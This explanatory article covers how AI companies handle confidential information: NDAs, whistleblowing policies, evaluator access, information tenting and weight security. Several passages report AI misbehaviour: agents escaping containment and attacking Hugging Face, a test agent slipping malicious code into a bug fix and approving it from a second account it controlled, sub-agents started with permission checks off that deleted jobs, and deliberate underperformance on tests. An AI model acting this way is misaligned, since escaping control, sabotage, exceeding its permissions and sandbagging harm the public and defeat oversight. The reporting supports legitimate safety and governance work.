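# Confidential information at AI companies: handling rules, safety staff's access and violations

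## What AI companies keep confidential and who handles it

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, restrict access to much of what they know about their systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, treat their model designs, unreleased models and much of their internal testing as confidential. Their employees work under information-handling policies, which set out who may access, store and share the company's non-public information, and how.

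Most technology firms have rules of this kind. In AI they create a particular difficulty, because the people who check a model for danger need much of the material that the company guards most closely. To find out whether a model has learned to deceive its testers, they will ask how the company trained it, what reasoning it produced during the tests and what it did when employees used it. Outside evaluators, independent organisations such as the nonprofit METR that a company lets examine its models or practices, face the same difficulty. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters wire story, a person familiar with talks between evaluators and AI companies said a key sticking point was that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.

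### The kinds of confidential information

Companies define confidential information broadly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside evaluators. One excerpt covers any information about OpenAI's business, finances, products, programming techniques, customers, suppliers, technology or research that an evaluator encounters during the work, as well as whatever the evaluator produces and the terms of the agreement itself. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that a third party was free to pass on. Under another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. The definition covers both a supplier's name and a model's design, although the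 harm from leaking them differs greatly.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on their own hardware, outside the company's monitoring, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Criminal groups, hostile states and competitors would gain from a theft, and the company could not recall the stolen copy. OpenAI studied part of this danger by adversarially fine-tuning gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released openly, to estimate whether a malicious actor could bring it to "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines that level as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. Many safety tests can be run while the weights stay secret, because they need only the ability to query the model. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through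 an interface that let it query the model, including a version without the usual safeguards.

Architecture is the internal design of a model, as distinct from its weights. Competitors have the most to gain from this information, because an engineer can explain a design idea or a training method in a short conversation and a rival can apply it to its next model. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access close to an employee's but withheld architectural details. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic added that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

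The harm from a leaked design is mostly commercial, but the design can also matter a lot for safety. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a September 2026 article about OpenAI's model Astra. The model reportedly used a design that improved performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to humans. A competitor would want to know how the design improved performance, while a safety researcher would want to know how it reduced visibility. Neither could learn this without learning most of the rest of the design.

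Training data and compute figures are sensitive for similar reasons. In Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything about its safety work because some details would help malicious actors and others, such as those about compute and training, are commercially sensitive. A rival that knows how much computing power went into a model can estimate what the model cost and how large the next one may be. A detailed list of training data would let a rival copy the mixture, and would let authors and publishers look for their own work in it. Public descriptions therefore stay general. A passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* describes the training data for two Claude 4 models as a proprietary mix of public web pages, non-public data from third parties, contractors' work, data from users who had opted in and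 data that Anthropic generated itself. An evaluator may need far more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out an assessment at OpenAI that includes whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, which an evaluator cannot determine from a list of source categories.

Competitors can learn from unreleased models and their test results what has become possible and roughly when it will reach the market. OpenAI's contracts class both the models and their outputs as confidential, along with anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using them. People who bet on release dates could also profit from this information. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) lists forecasting on public prediction markets among the easy mistakes for its own staff to make. Another is confirming that METR does *not*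 have access to a given model, because a listener can then work out by exclusion which models it does have. Some results could also endanger the public, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological or cyber task could serve as instructions.

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Agent logs record what AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with some independence) did and in what order. Safety staff value both for monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI has given several evaluators direct access to the chain of thought because some cases of deliberate underperformance in tests might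 only show up there. Competitors could use the chain of thought to train their own models, and an attacker could study the logs to learn what the monitoring misses. The logs may also contain customers' documents or working passwords.

The volume of material is also a practical problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that the outside investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. A few selected extracts would have been easier to protect, but the company under investigation would have chosen the evidence.

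Incident records, which describe what went wrong and why, can help an attacker repeat a method that worked. They are also useful to people with a legitimate complaint. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company may thus want to withhold an incident record because it describes an unrepaired weakness, because it would support a lawsuit, or for both reasons. Withholding the record protects the public in the first case and the company in the second, but an outsider who cannot read it has trouble telling which reason applies.

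Customer data and legally privileged advice were the other two categories that Anthropic withheld from METR. Customers' prompts and files could help their rivals or a blackmailer, and most of the harm from a leak would fall on the customers. Privileged advice is what lawyers tell the company in confidence. It would help the company's opponents in court, and sharing it with an outsider may end its legal protection. Commercial plans, such as prices, fundraising and launch dates, interest competitors and investors. They usually reveal little about whether a model is dangerous, although an evaluator can tell from a launch date how much time remains for testing.

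### Access, handling and disclosure

Rules on confidential information cover access (who may see it), handling (how those people may store, copy and send it) and disclosure (whether they may tell outsiders). Someone can follow one of these rules and break another. For example, an engineer who is allowed to read a test result may violate a handling rule by sending it through a personal messaging app, even to a colleague who is also allowed to read it.

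One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers the risk that Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that section, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers had seen. They had a version that included five passages Anthropic redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

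METR's published rules show the general pattern for handling confidential information. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and puts the level at the front of channel and document names so that staff don't have to remember it. Its systems block external sharing of a document unless someone has explicitly marked it as shareable. METR encrypts certain sensitive materials so that they open only on authorised devices.

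As the last step, METR (2026) posted the review in May, with an appendix on how METR had conducted it. The five passages stayed out of Anthropic's public report, and METR tried to indicate each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. Readers could therefore see where METR had relied on such evidence, but they could not check whether it had interpreted the evidence correctly.

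OpenAI separates the same three matters when it handles flaws it finds in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it restricts access to the mailing list on which staff manage reports of these flaws, prefers private channels to public bug trackers, and usually waits for the vendor's consent before telling the public. The distinction also affects how to read an accusation. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it cited its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (quoted in Bell, *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'*). That wording does not necessarily mean that the researchers were accused of disclosing anything to an outsider.

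### The people who handle it

Researchers and engineers produce most of the sensitive material and use it every day. Safety staff test the models, study alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and monitoring, assess risk and investigate incidents. Some also deal with outsiders as part of their jobs. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, described himself in a post as the company's main technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation (quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026).

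Security teams defend the company against intruders and against insider risk, the risk that someone with legitimate access leaks, steals or misuses information, deliberately or by mistake. By early 2024, OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse anomalous activity, promote a secure culture and work with other departments to reduce risks, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Because the term includes mistakes, an employee whose job involves passing technical material to evaluators presents an insider risk even when acting in good faith.

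Executives decide what to release and which exceptions to allow. Other bodies, at or above their level, have a specific safety role. At OpenAI, staff may take decisions about a model's safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee, drawn from the board of the OpenAI Foundation, may oversee those decisions. Such a committee depends heavily on what employees show it, so rules that discourage employees from sharing a finding could affect what the board knows as well as what the public knows.

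Outside evaluators receive selected material under contract. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to the company's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Experts have questioned the evaluators' independence because each company chooses its own.

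Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute examine models under voluntary agreements, and Anthropic has given both access to its systems at various stages of development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI used early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, was built. CAISI later found two new vulnerabilities that could, under certain circumstances, have let an attacker take remote control of the systems the agent could reach. Regulators and state attorneys general, by contrast, may have the legal power to demand records that a company would prefer to keep confidential.

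### What the public can learn about the rules

AI companies publish little of their internal policies on handling information. METR's post is a rare public example, but METR is an evaluator rather than a developer, and the post only outlines its policy, with a few excerpts. Outsiders have to rely on other evidence about developers, which reveals more about their dealings with evaluators than about the rules their employees must follow.

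Contracts give the most exact wording, but OpenAI calls its published excerpts "illustrative", and they come from agreements with evaluators, so they cannot establish what an employee has promised. Published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set out which capabilities the company tracks and what safeguards it requires at each level, but they help little with questions such as who may open a particular file. Court papers can make internal records public, but a complaint like California's presents one party's allegations, which OpenAI can contest.

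Company statements and former staff's accounts both come from people with an interest in the outcome. In its note on the 2026 dismissals, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI referred to a breach beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter but did not specify it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason verbally and put nothing in writing. If so, there is no dismissal letter to check either version against. Press reports fill some of the gap, often with unnamed sources. Several outlets covered the dismissals by relaying the same Wall Street Journal reporting, so their articles are not independent confirmations.

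Even evaluators' publications may go through a company's confidentiality review. METR noted at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

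## Written rules on handling and sharing information

Several documents govern what an AI company's employees may do with its information. The confidentiality agreement is a contract that employees usually sign when they join, and it still applies after they leave. The code of conduct and its attached policies are the company's own rules, which it can revise more easily than a contract. They cover matters the contract leaves open, such as which messaging app to use. Breaking a policy can get an employee fired, and breaking the contract can also lead to a lawsuit.

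### Confidentiality agreements

One of Anthropic's confidentiality clauses is public. A safety researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research took a contract at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models. The researcher later posted the contract's confidentiality section, after Anthropic's communications staff agreed. The researcher described it as a standard agreement.

The clause covers any information about Anthropic that is not generally known outside the company, whether the contractor reads, hears or observes it. This includes algorithms, unpublished research and hardware configurations, as well as price lists and colleagues' names, pay and expertise. The contractor may use this information only for Anthropic's benefit, and only as far as the work requires. The contractor needs written authorisation for each disclosure to an outsider, and may copy the information only with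 permission or in the ordinary course of the work.

The contractor's duty of secrecy under Anthropic's clause has no end date and lasts until the information becomes widely known through no wrongdoing by the contractor or anyone else who owed secrecy. OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are milder, and most of the secrecy ends after two years. Anthropic's clause also covers secrets entrusted to the company by customers and partners, and it forbids the contractor to bring in the secrets of former clients. AI researchers often move between rivals, and a company that uses a rival's documents may itself be sued.

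A clause this broad gives a safety researcher little practical guidance. It applies equally to a model's architecture and a colleague's job title. Read literally, it requires written permission for any conference remark about unpublished work. Companies therefore need further rules to separate the information that could do serious harm from the rest.

### The 2024 exit agreements at OpenAI

A non-disparagement agreement bars the person who signs it from criticizing the company, even if every fact behind the criticism is public. Someone who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can still say in public that the company released a model recklessly, provided they reveal nothing secret to support the claim.

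OpenAI's use of these agreements came to light in May 2024, shortly after the company dissolved one of its best-known safety teams and several employees left. According to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, employees raised concerns that the company had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements tied to their shares. Anyone who then spoke out against OpenAI could have missed lucrative share deals. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could sell their shares mainly in deals it arranged.

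The agreements got much of their force from their link to vested shares, which are pay that employees have already earned by staying for an agreed period. A company cannot threaten former employees with dismissal, but it can make them fear losing these shares.

After some pushback, OpenAI revised its process for departing staff and said it would release former employees from the agreements. On 4 June, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "Right to Warn" letter, asking for whistleblower protections and "a culture of open criticism", as TechRepublic reported. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed it, credited the company for the change but wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something. That risk remained because former staff who could now criticise OpenAI still had to keep its information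 confidential, and their criticism would be easy to dismiss if they couldn't support it with evidence.

In July, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cites the Washington Post, their letter alleged that the agreements could have penalised workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and that they made workers waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation. These claims were more serious than the one about disparagement, because a regulator can investigate in confidence without publishing a company's secrets.

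The episode also drew attention to Anthropic's contracts. One of the company's cofounders acknowledged that some of its past non-disparagement agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. The cofounder said that they could, and that Anthropic would not enforce such an agreement against someone who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company. That promise may not cover other criticism, such as of how the company treats its staff. An Anthropic employee wrote that they did not believe they had signed any such agreement, and that they had confirmed before joining that they would be free to call a release reckless.

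By 2026, OpenAI staff could express harsh opinions in public. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reproduces posts the researchers wrote before their dismissal. In one, Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, identified himself as an OpenAI employee and put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. OpenAI denies dismissing them for speaking out.

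### Conduct, channels and personal gain

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's handling rules comes from its Raising Concerns Policy, which explains how staff can report misconduct and concerns about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026). The policy, revised in January 2026, gives examples of misconduct that staff should report. For the rules themselves, it refers staff to a "Behavior Spec", employee handbooks and other company policies.

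OpenAI's written rules give examples of violations. Those involving confidential information are disclosing it to third parties without authorisation, including leaking it to the media, and using a former employer's confidential documents at OpenAI. The security examples are improperly accessing systems, bypassing access controls, mishandling restricted data and taking internal information out of the company. The rules treat moving documents outside OpenAI's IT systems as theft unless the law protects doing so.

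Communication channels appear in two places on the list. The heading on business records includes "using non-approved communication channels", next to failing to keep records under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve documents that may matter in a lawsuit). The heading on security includes the unauthorised creation or use of alternative channels. The company evidently wants to be able to produce messages later and to keep information within systems it can protect and monitor. Under either heading, an employee could commit misconduct by sending a message that contains nothing confidential.

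Disappearing messages can improve security at the expense of record-keeping. Nobody can read a deleted message on a stolen phone, but the company cannot produce it in court or check what it contained. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages on Signal a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. He may well be right about security, but deleting messages for that reason would still break a rule that requires staff to keep them.

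The policy also treats using OpenAI's information for personal purposes as theft, and it lists self-dealing and undisclosed activities among conflicts of interest. A ban on personal gain covers cases that a ban on disclosure would miss. For example, an employee could buy shares in a chip supplier before OpenAI announces a large order, or bet on a model's release date, without disclosing anything.

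The policy gives these examples but does not list the approved channels, name the people who can authorise a disclosure or define "restricted data". An outsider cannot tell from the term "restricted" alone whether an unpublished safety result belongs in that category. METR's six confidentiality levels are an example of a fuller classification scheme. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include intentional breaches of its own AI safety policies, but the examples on security and confidential information do not require the breach to be intentional. The published wording therefore gives less protection to an employee who mishandles a file by accident than to one who overlooks a safety procedure, though the detailed policies may well allow for honest errors.

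### Review before publication

AI companies also review what their researchers want to publish. Reviewers can catch trade secrets and information hazards, which are findings that could help someone cause harm. They can also delay or weaken a paper that embarrasses the company, and readers of the published version cannot tell what the reviewers removed.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He wrote in a post that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He named its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the people who had commented on drafts of the post, and OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his future work. He had not decided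 whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. His apparent lack of hostility toward the company makes his complaint more credible, but it is still one person's account of a process that outsiders cannot inspect.

Meyer also recalls an earlier dispute in which Altman criticised Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for coauthoring a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. The paper was already out, so this was not a review before publication. However, a researcher who hears of such a reaction may soften their next draft before any reviewer sees it.

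In 2025 another researcher left OpenAI over limits on research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The company denied suppressing research, and its spokesman Rob Friedlander said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. OpenAI could have expanded this research and still held back some findings, so the reply does not settle the accusation. An outsider would need the drafts and the reviewers' comments to settle it, and these are confidential.

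Some safety research does pass company review. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak, who had not yet joined OpenAI, led a paper that argued for preserving the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Their coauthors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper's conclusion applied to the whole industry, however, and a paper that criticized one company's product would be a harder test of a review process.

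Companies can also review informal writing. The Redwood researcher's online post announcing the contract with Anthropic included a note that Anthropic's communications team had reviewed the post. The note let readers take the company's influence into account.

### Policies for raising concerns

A researcher who cannot publish a concern can still report it inside the company. OpenAI was the first major AI company to disclose its policy for such reports, in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that the disclosure followed a damaging public row and raises the question of how much of the policy was public relations. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic has since published one.

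OpenAI's reporting route depends on the kind of concern. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal department or Global Security Investigations, among others. Global Security Investigations also questioned the three safety researchers in 2026, so someone with a complaint about a leak investigation would have reason to report it elsewhere. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

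OpenAI prefers that staff first raise AI safety concerns through ordinary discussion, because judging these concerns often requires a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance at any time. Compliance consults subject experts and may pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

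The purpose of this process is to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation. A researcher who believes that well-informed executives have made a dangerous choice may therefore be told that the process worked as intended. OpenAI warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

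Both kinds of report can be anonymous. OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance exchange messages with reporters without learning who they are. The company says it has no access to metadata that would identify them. Anonymity may give a safety researcher little protection in practice, because if only five people know about a test result, a report describing it narrows the possible reporters to those five.

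Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of more capable models. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, points out that other misconduct and breaches of law fall under separate Anthropic policies that were not public. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and staff can submit them anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX. The channel seems to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as employees and board members. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions two further routes for staff: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

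OpenAI's policy sets no limit on the confidential information an internal report may contain. The company promises to share the information only with a small number of people who need it. The policy does not say what a researcher should do if their concern involves a project that Compliance staff have no permission to see.

Staff at OpenAI are also "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", and need not tell the company in advance. These terms differ markedly from the contracts that the whistleblowers described in 2024. The policy's examples of outside authorities are all public bodies, such as regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress and the California Attorney General. An appendix for the European Union adds that the law there protects disclosure to the media or civil society groups only in limited circumstances.

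In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among frontier AI companies. AIWI had assessed the 2024 version with experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. AIWI compared published policies, so its praise doesn't show how OpenAI treats the people who use the policy.

### A draft memo and an outside expert

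These policies are for people who want to report something, but safety researchers more often want advice. Suppose a researcher has drafted a memo arguing that a planned model design would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The memo describes the design in two paragraphs and cites one unpublished test result. She wants comments from an expert at a nonprofit who has worked on the problem for years. A clear rule would settle five points before she sends the memo.

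| Point | What the researcher needs to know | What OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy provides |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Whether the design, the test result and her own argument have different levels of protection | Mentions "restricted data" without a definition |
| Recipient | Whether this expert may see the memo, and whether a contract with the company would change the answer | Treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct; permits reports to public authorities |
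| Channel | Which app or system to use | Treats the use of non-approved channels as misconduct; does not list the approved ones |
| Approver | Who can give permission, and whether it covers the conversation, the document or both | Names nobody |
| Record | What proof of the permission and the exchange to keep | Treats failure to keep records under a legal hold as misconduct; has no rule on recording permissions |

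By August 2026, Balesni and some colleagues at OpenAI had written a proposal that companies should agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's written reasoning. Balesni told the Wall Street Journal that he removed the company's secrets from the proposal before sharing it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. He said OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it. OpenAI's investigators later named Greenblatt as a suspected leaker, which he denies, and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

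Balesni said that his recipient was approved and that he had removed the secrets from the text. But permission to discuss a proposal with someone does not clearly include permission to send them the text, and it does not make every app acceptable. An author and the company may also disagree about what is secret. A memo that never describes a new design may still reveal that the company is considering one. According to Free Press Journal, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

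Anthropic has given clearer answers, but only for one recipient, METR. The company told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, which include model architectures. METR's six embedded staff have company hardware and access to internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. A researcher at Anthropic could therefore remove the memo's two paragraphs on the design and show METR's staff the rest on the company's systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also explains what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise in testing frontier models and no equity in the company under evaluation. An academic could meet both conditions and still have no agreement with Anthropic. If the researcher's contract resembled the contractor's, she would need written authorisation to send the academic the memo.

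OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced in November 2026, introduce some rules of this kind. The company has approved certain employees in advance to talk to its assessors, and assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. If anyone else contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Apollo Research's account in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A researcher without this approval therefore cannot discuss a doubt with an assessor without the company learning of it. The arrangement covers only four organisations.

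In their letter, the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to set out more generally how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in a staff memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, but this general agreement does not specify which apps researchers may use.

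Until a company publishes such rules internally, the researcher's safest course is to ask in writing. She can name the expert, attach the exact text, say which channel she would use, and keep the reply. The answer would settle most of the points in the table, but it may take weeks, and the design could be final by then. The person who decides may also be the manager whose project the memo criticises. A workable rule would therefore need a deadline for the answer and an approver from outside the project.

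## How access is limited inside the company

Besides restricting what employees may share, companies decide who can access confidential information. Software enforces many of these decisions because most of the material is stored in files and computer systems. The usual principle is least privilege, under which each person or program has only the permissions its work requires.

### From request to removal

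OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service that staff use to request access to company systems. For example, a researcher might request access to the storage that holds an unreleased model's weights because the model behaves oddly after a training run.

When an employee searches for a resource in AccessManager, GPT-4 suggests a suitable role, meaning a bundle of permissions, for them to request. OpenAI built the model into AccessManager to steer people away from broad roles, which would spare them from filing more requests later but would also open files they never need. People check the model's suggestions in case it proposes the wrong role.

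She then gives a reason. Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, a 2023 statement, recommends that staff ask a coworker for time-limited access "with a business justification". A vague reason such as "debugging a training run" makes this step nearly useless, because it fits many honest requests and a thief could write it too. If she names the run, the files and the date she expects to finish, the approver can check those details, and a later reviewer can compare them with what she did.

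An employee's request for access then needs approval. OpenAI's policies specify who can approve access to each resource, and they require more than one approver for stored model weights. An approver who works closely with the employee can judge whether she needs the files, but he shares her deadlines and will want his own requests approved. An approver from another team is more independent but knows less about the work. Either may start approving requests out of habit.

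A second approval also adds little protection if one party controls both accounts. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a company document, describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 on models with their usual safeguards off. In the most serious case, an AI agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix that it proposed to an open-source project, then approved the change from a second account it controlled. The target was a public project, not an AI company's internal system, but companies that require a second approval for code changes or access requests have to guard against the same trick.

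Her permission is then temporary, because AccessManager's grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. Automatic renewal would defeat the purpose of this limit, and the limit doesn't affect what she has already copied or learned.

Logging should record what she does in the meantime, but it often has gaps. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company was not logging that employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one sub-agent deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had read files instead, the company might never have noticed.

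Someone should later review whether a researcher still needs the access she was given. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for regular review of the controls on access to unreleased models' parameters. Reviewers have a weak incentive to remove permissions, since a researcher who loses one she needs will complain immediately, while an unnecessary one usually causes no visible trouble. Exceptions are even harder to review. OpenAI allows them where research requires flexibility, provided that other controls compensate. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. A temporary exception needs an end date and a person responsible for closing it.

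Finally, a company should remove access when a project ends or someone changes teams. Automatic expiry handles permissions granted through the approval system, but it may miss shared folders, mailing lists, meeting recordings and API keys (credentials that let a program use a model). People can easily keep these after they stop needing them, because people often don't think of them as grants of access.

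Companies can also leave unintended access routes open. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the route had been open for weeks.

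### Need-to-know access and compartments

Under need-to-know access, people get only the information their current task requires, whatever their seniority. This extends least privilege from computer systems to information in any form, including conversation. A compartment applies the rule to a project by naming the people cleared for it. A senior engineer who can open some of the company's most sensitive files may therefore know nothing about a new model that a colleague is building.

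Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the October 2024 entry describes plans to limit access inside the company. Anthropic intended to introduce several clearance levels, classify its data and give each role its own detailed permissions. These controls would cover training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training begins. The company would also divide information into compartments by type of asset, to limit the damage from one attack and reduce insider risk. Researchers would get tools for working with a model without direct access to its weights. Anthropic called these plans non-binding, so they show what the company considered good practice, but not necessarily what it built.

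In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI used "information tenting" to restrict employees' access to sensitive algorithms and new products, according to *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025). While developing o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, OpenAI limited the project to designated team members.

The practice was hard on staff at first. "You either had everything or nothing," a person familiar with the policies told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. With an all-or-nothing tent, managers must either show the whole project to someone who needs a single test result or leave that person to work without the result. OpenAI has since refined the approach.

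The same reporting describes fingerprint scans at the entrances to certain office areas, offline computers for the most sensitive technology, and a policy of blocking outside connections unless someone approves them. OpenAI had already described a similar "deny-by-default" rule for outbound traffic from its research environment in June 2024. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) also mentions stricter vetting of staff. All these articles draw on the same newspaper's unnamed sources.

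The Financial Times linked the pace of the changes to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Design & Reuse reported that an OpenAI spokesperson denied the overhaul was a response to any single incident. It also noted that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, had joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

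Tents were a poor defence if distillation was the main worry, because a rival can collect a model's outputs as an ordinary customer, without an employee's help. Tents protect the methods behind the next model, which a rival cannot easily work out from that model's answers. Defences against distillation work on the outputs themselves. Anthropic, for example, shows users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. It also expects that blocking distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive, so the weights would then need stronger protection.

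### Controls on model weights

Security plans often start with the weights because someone who steals them avoids the cost of training the model, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run GPT-4 for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

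The weights are also easier to guard than the design. They take up terabytes, and most employees can do their jobs through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. Many more people need to know the design, and it can be explained in a short conversation.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published with the release, describes more than 100 new security controls. One of them, two-party control, requires an employee who needs the model's weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who steals one employee's password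 still lacks the key and the second person's authorisation.

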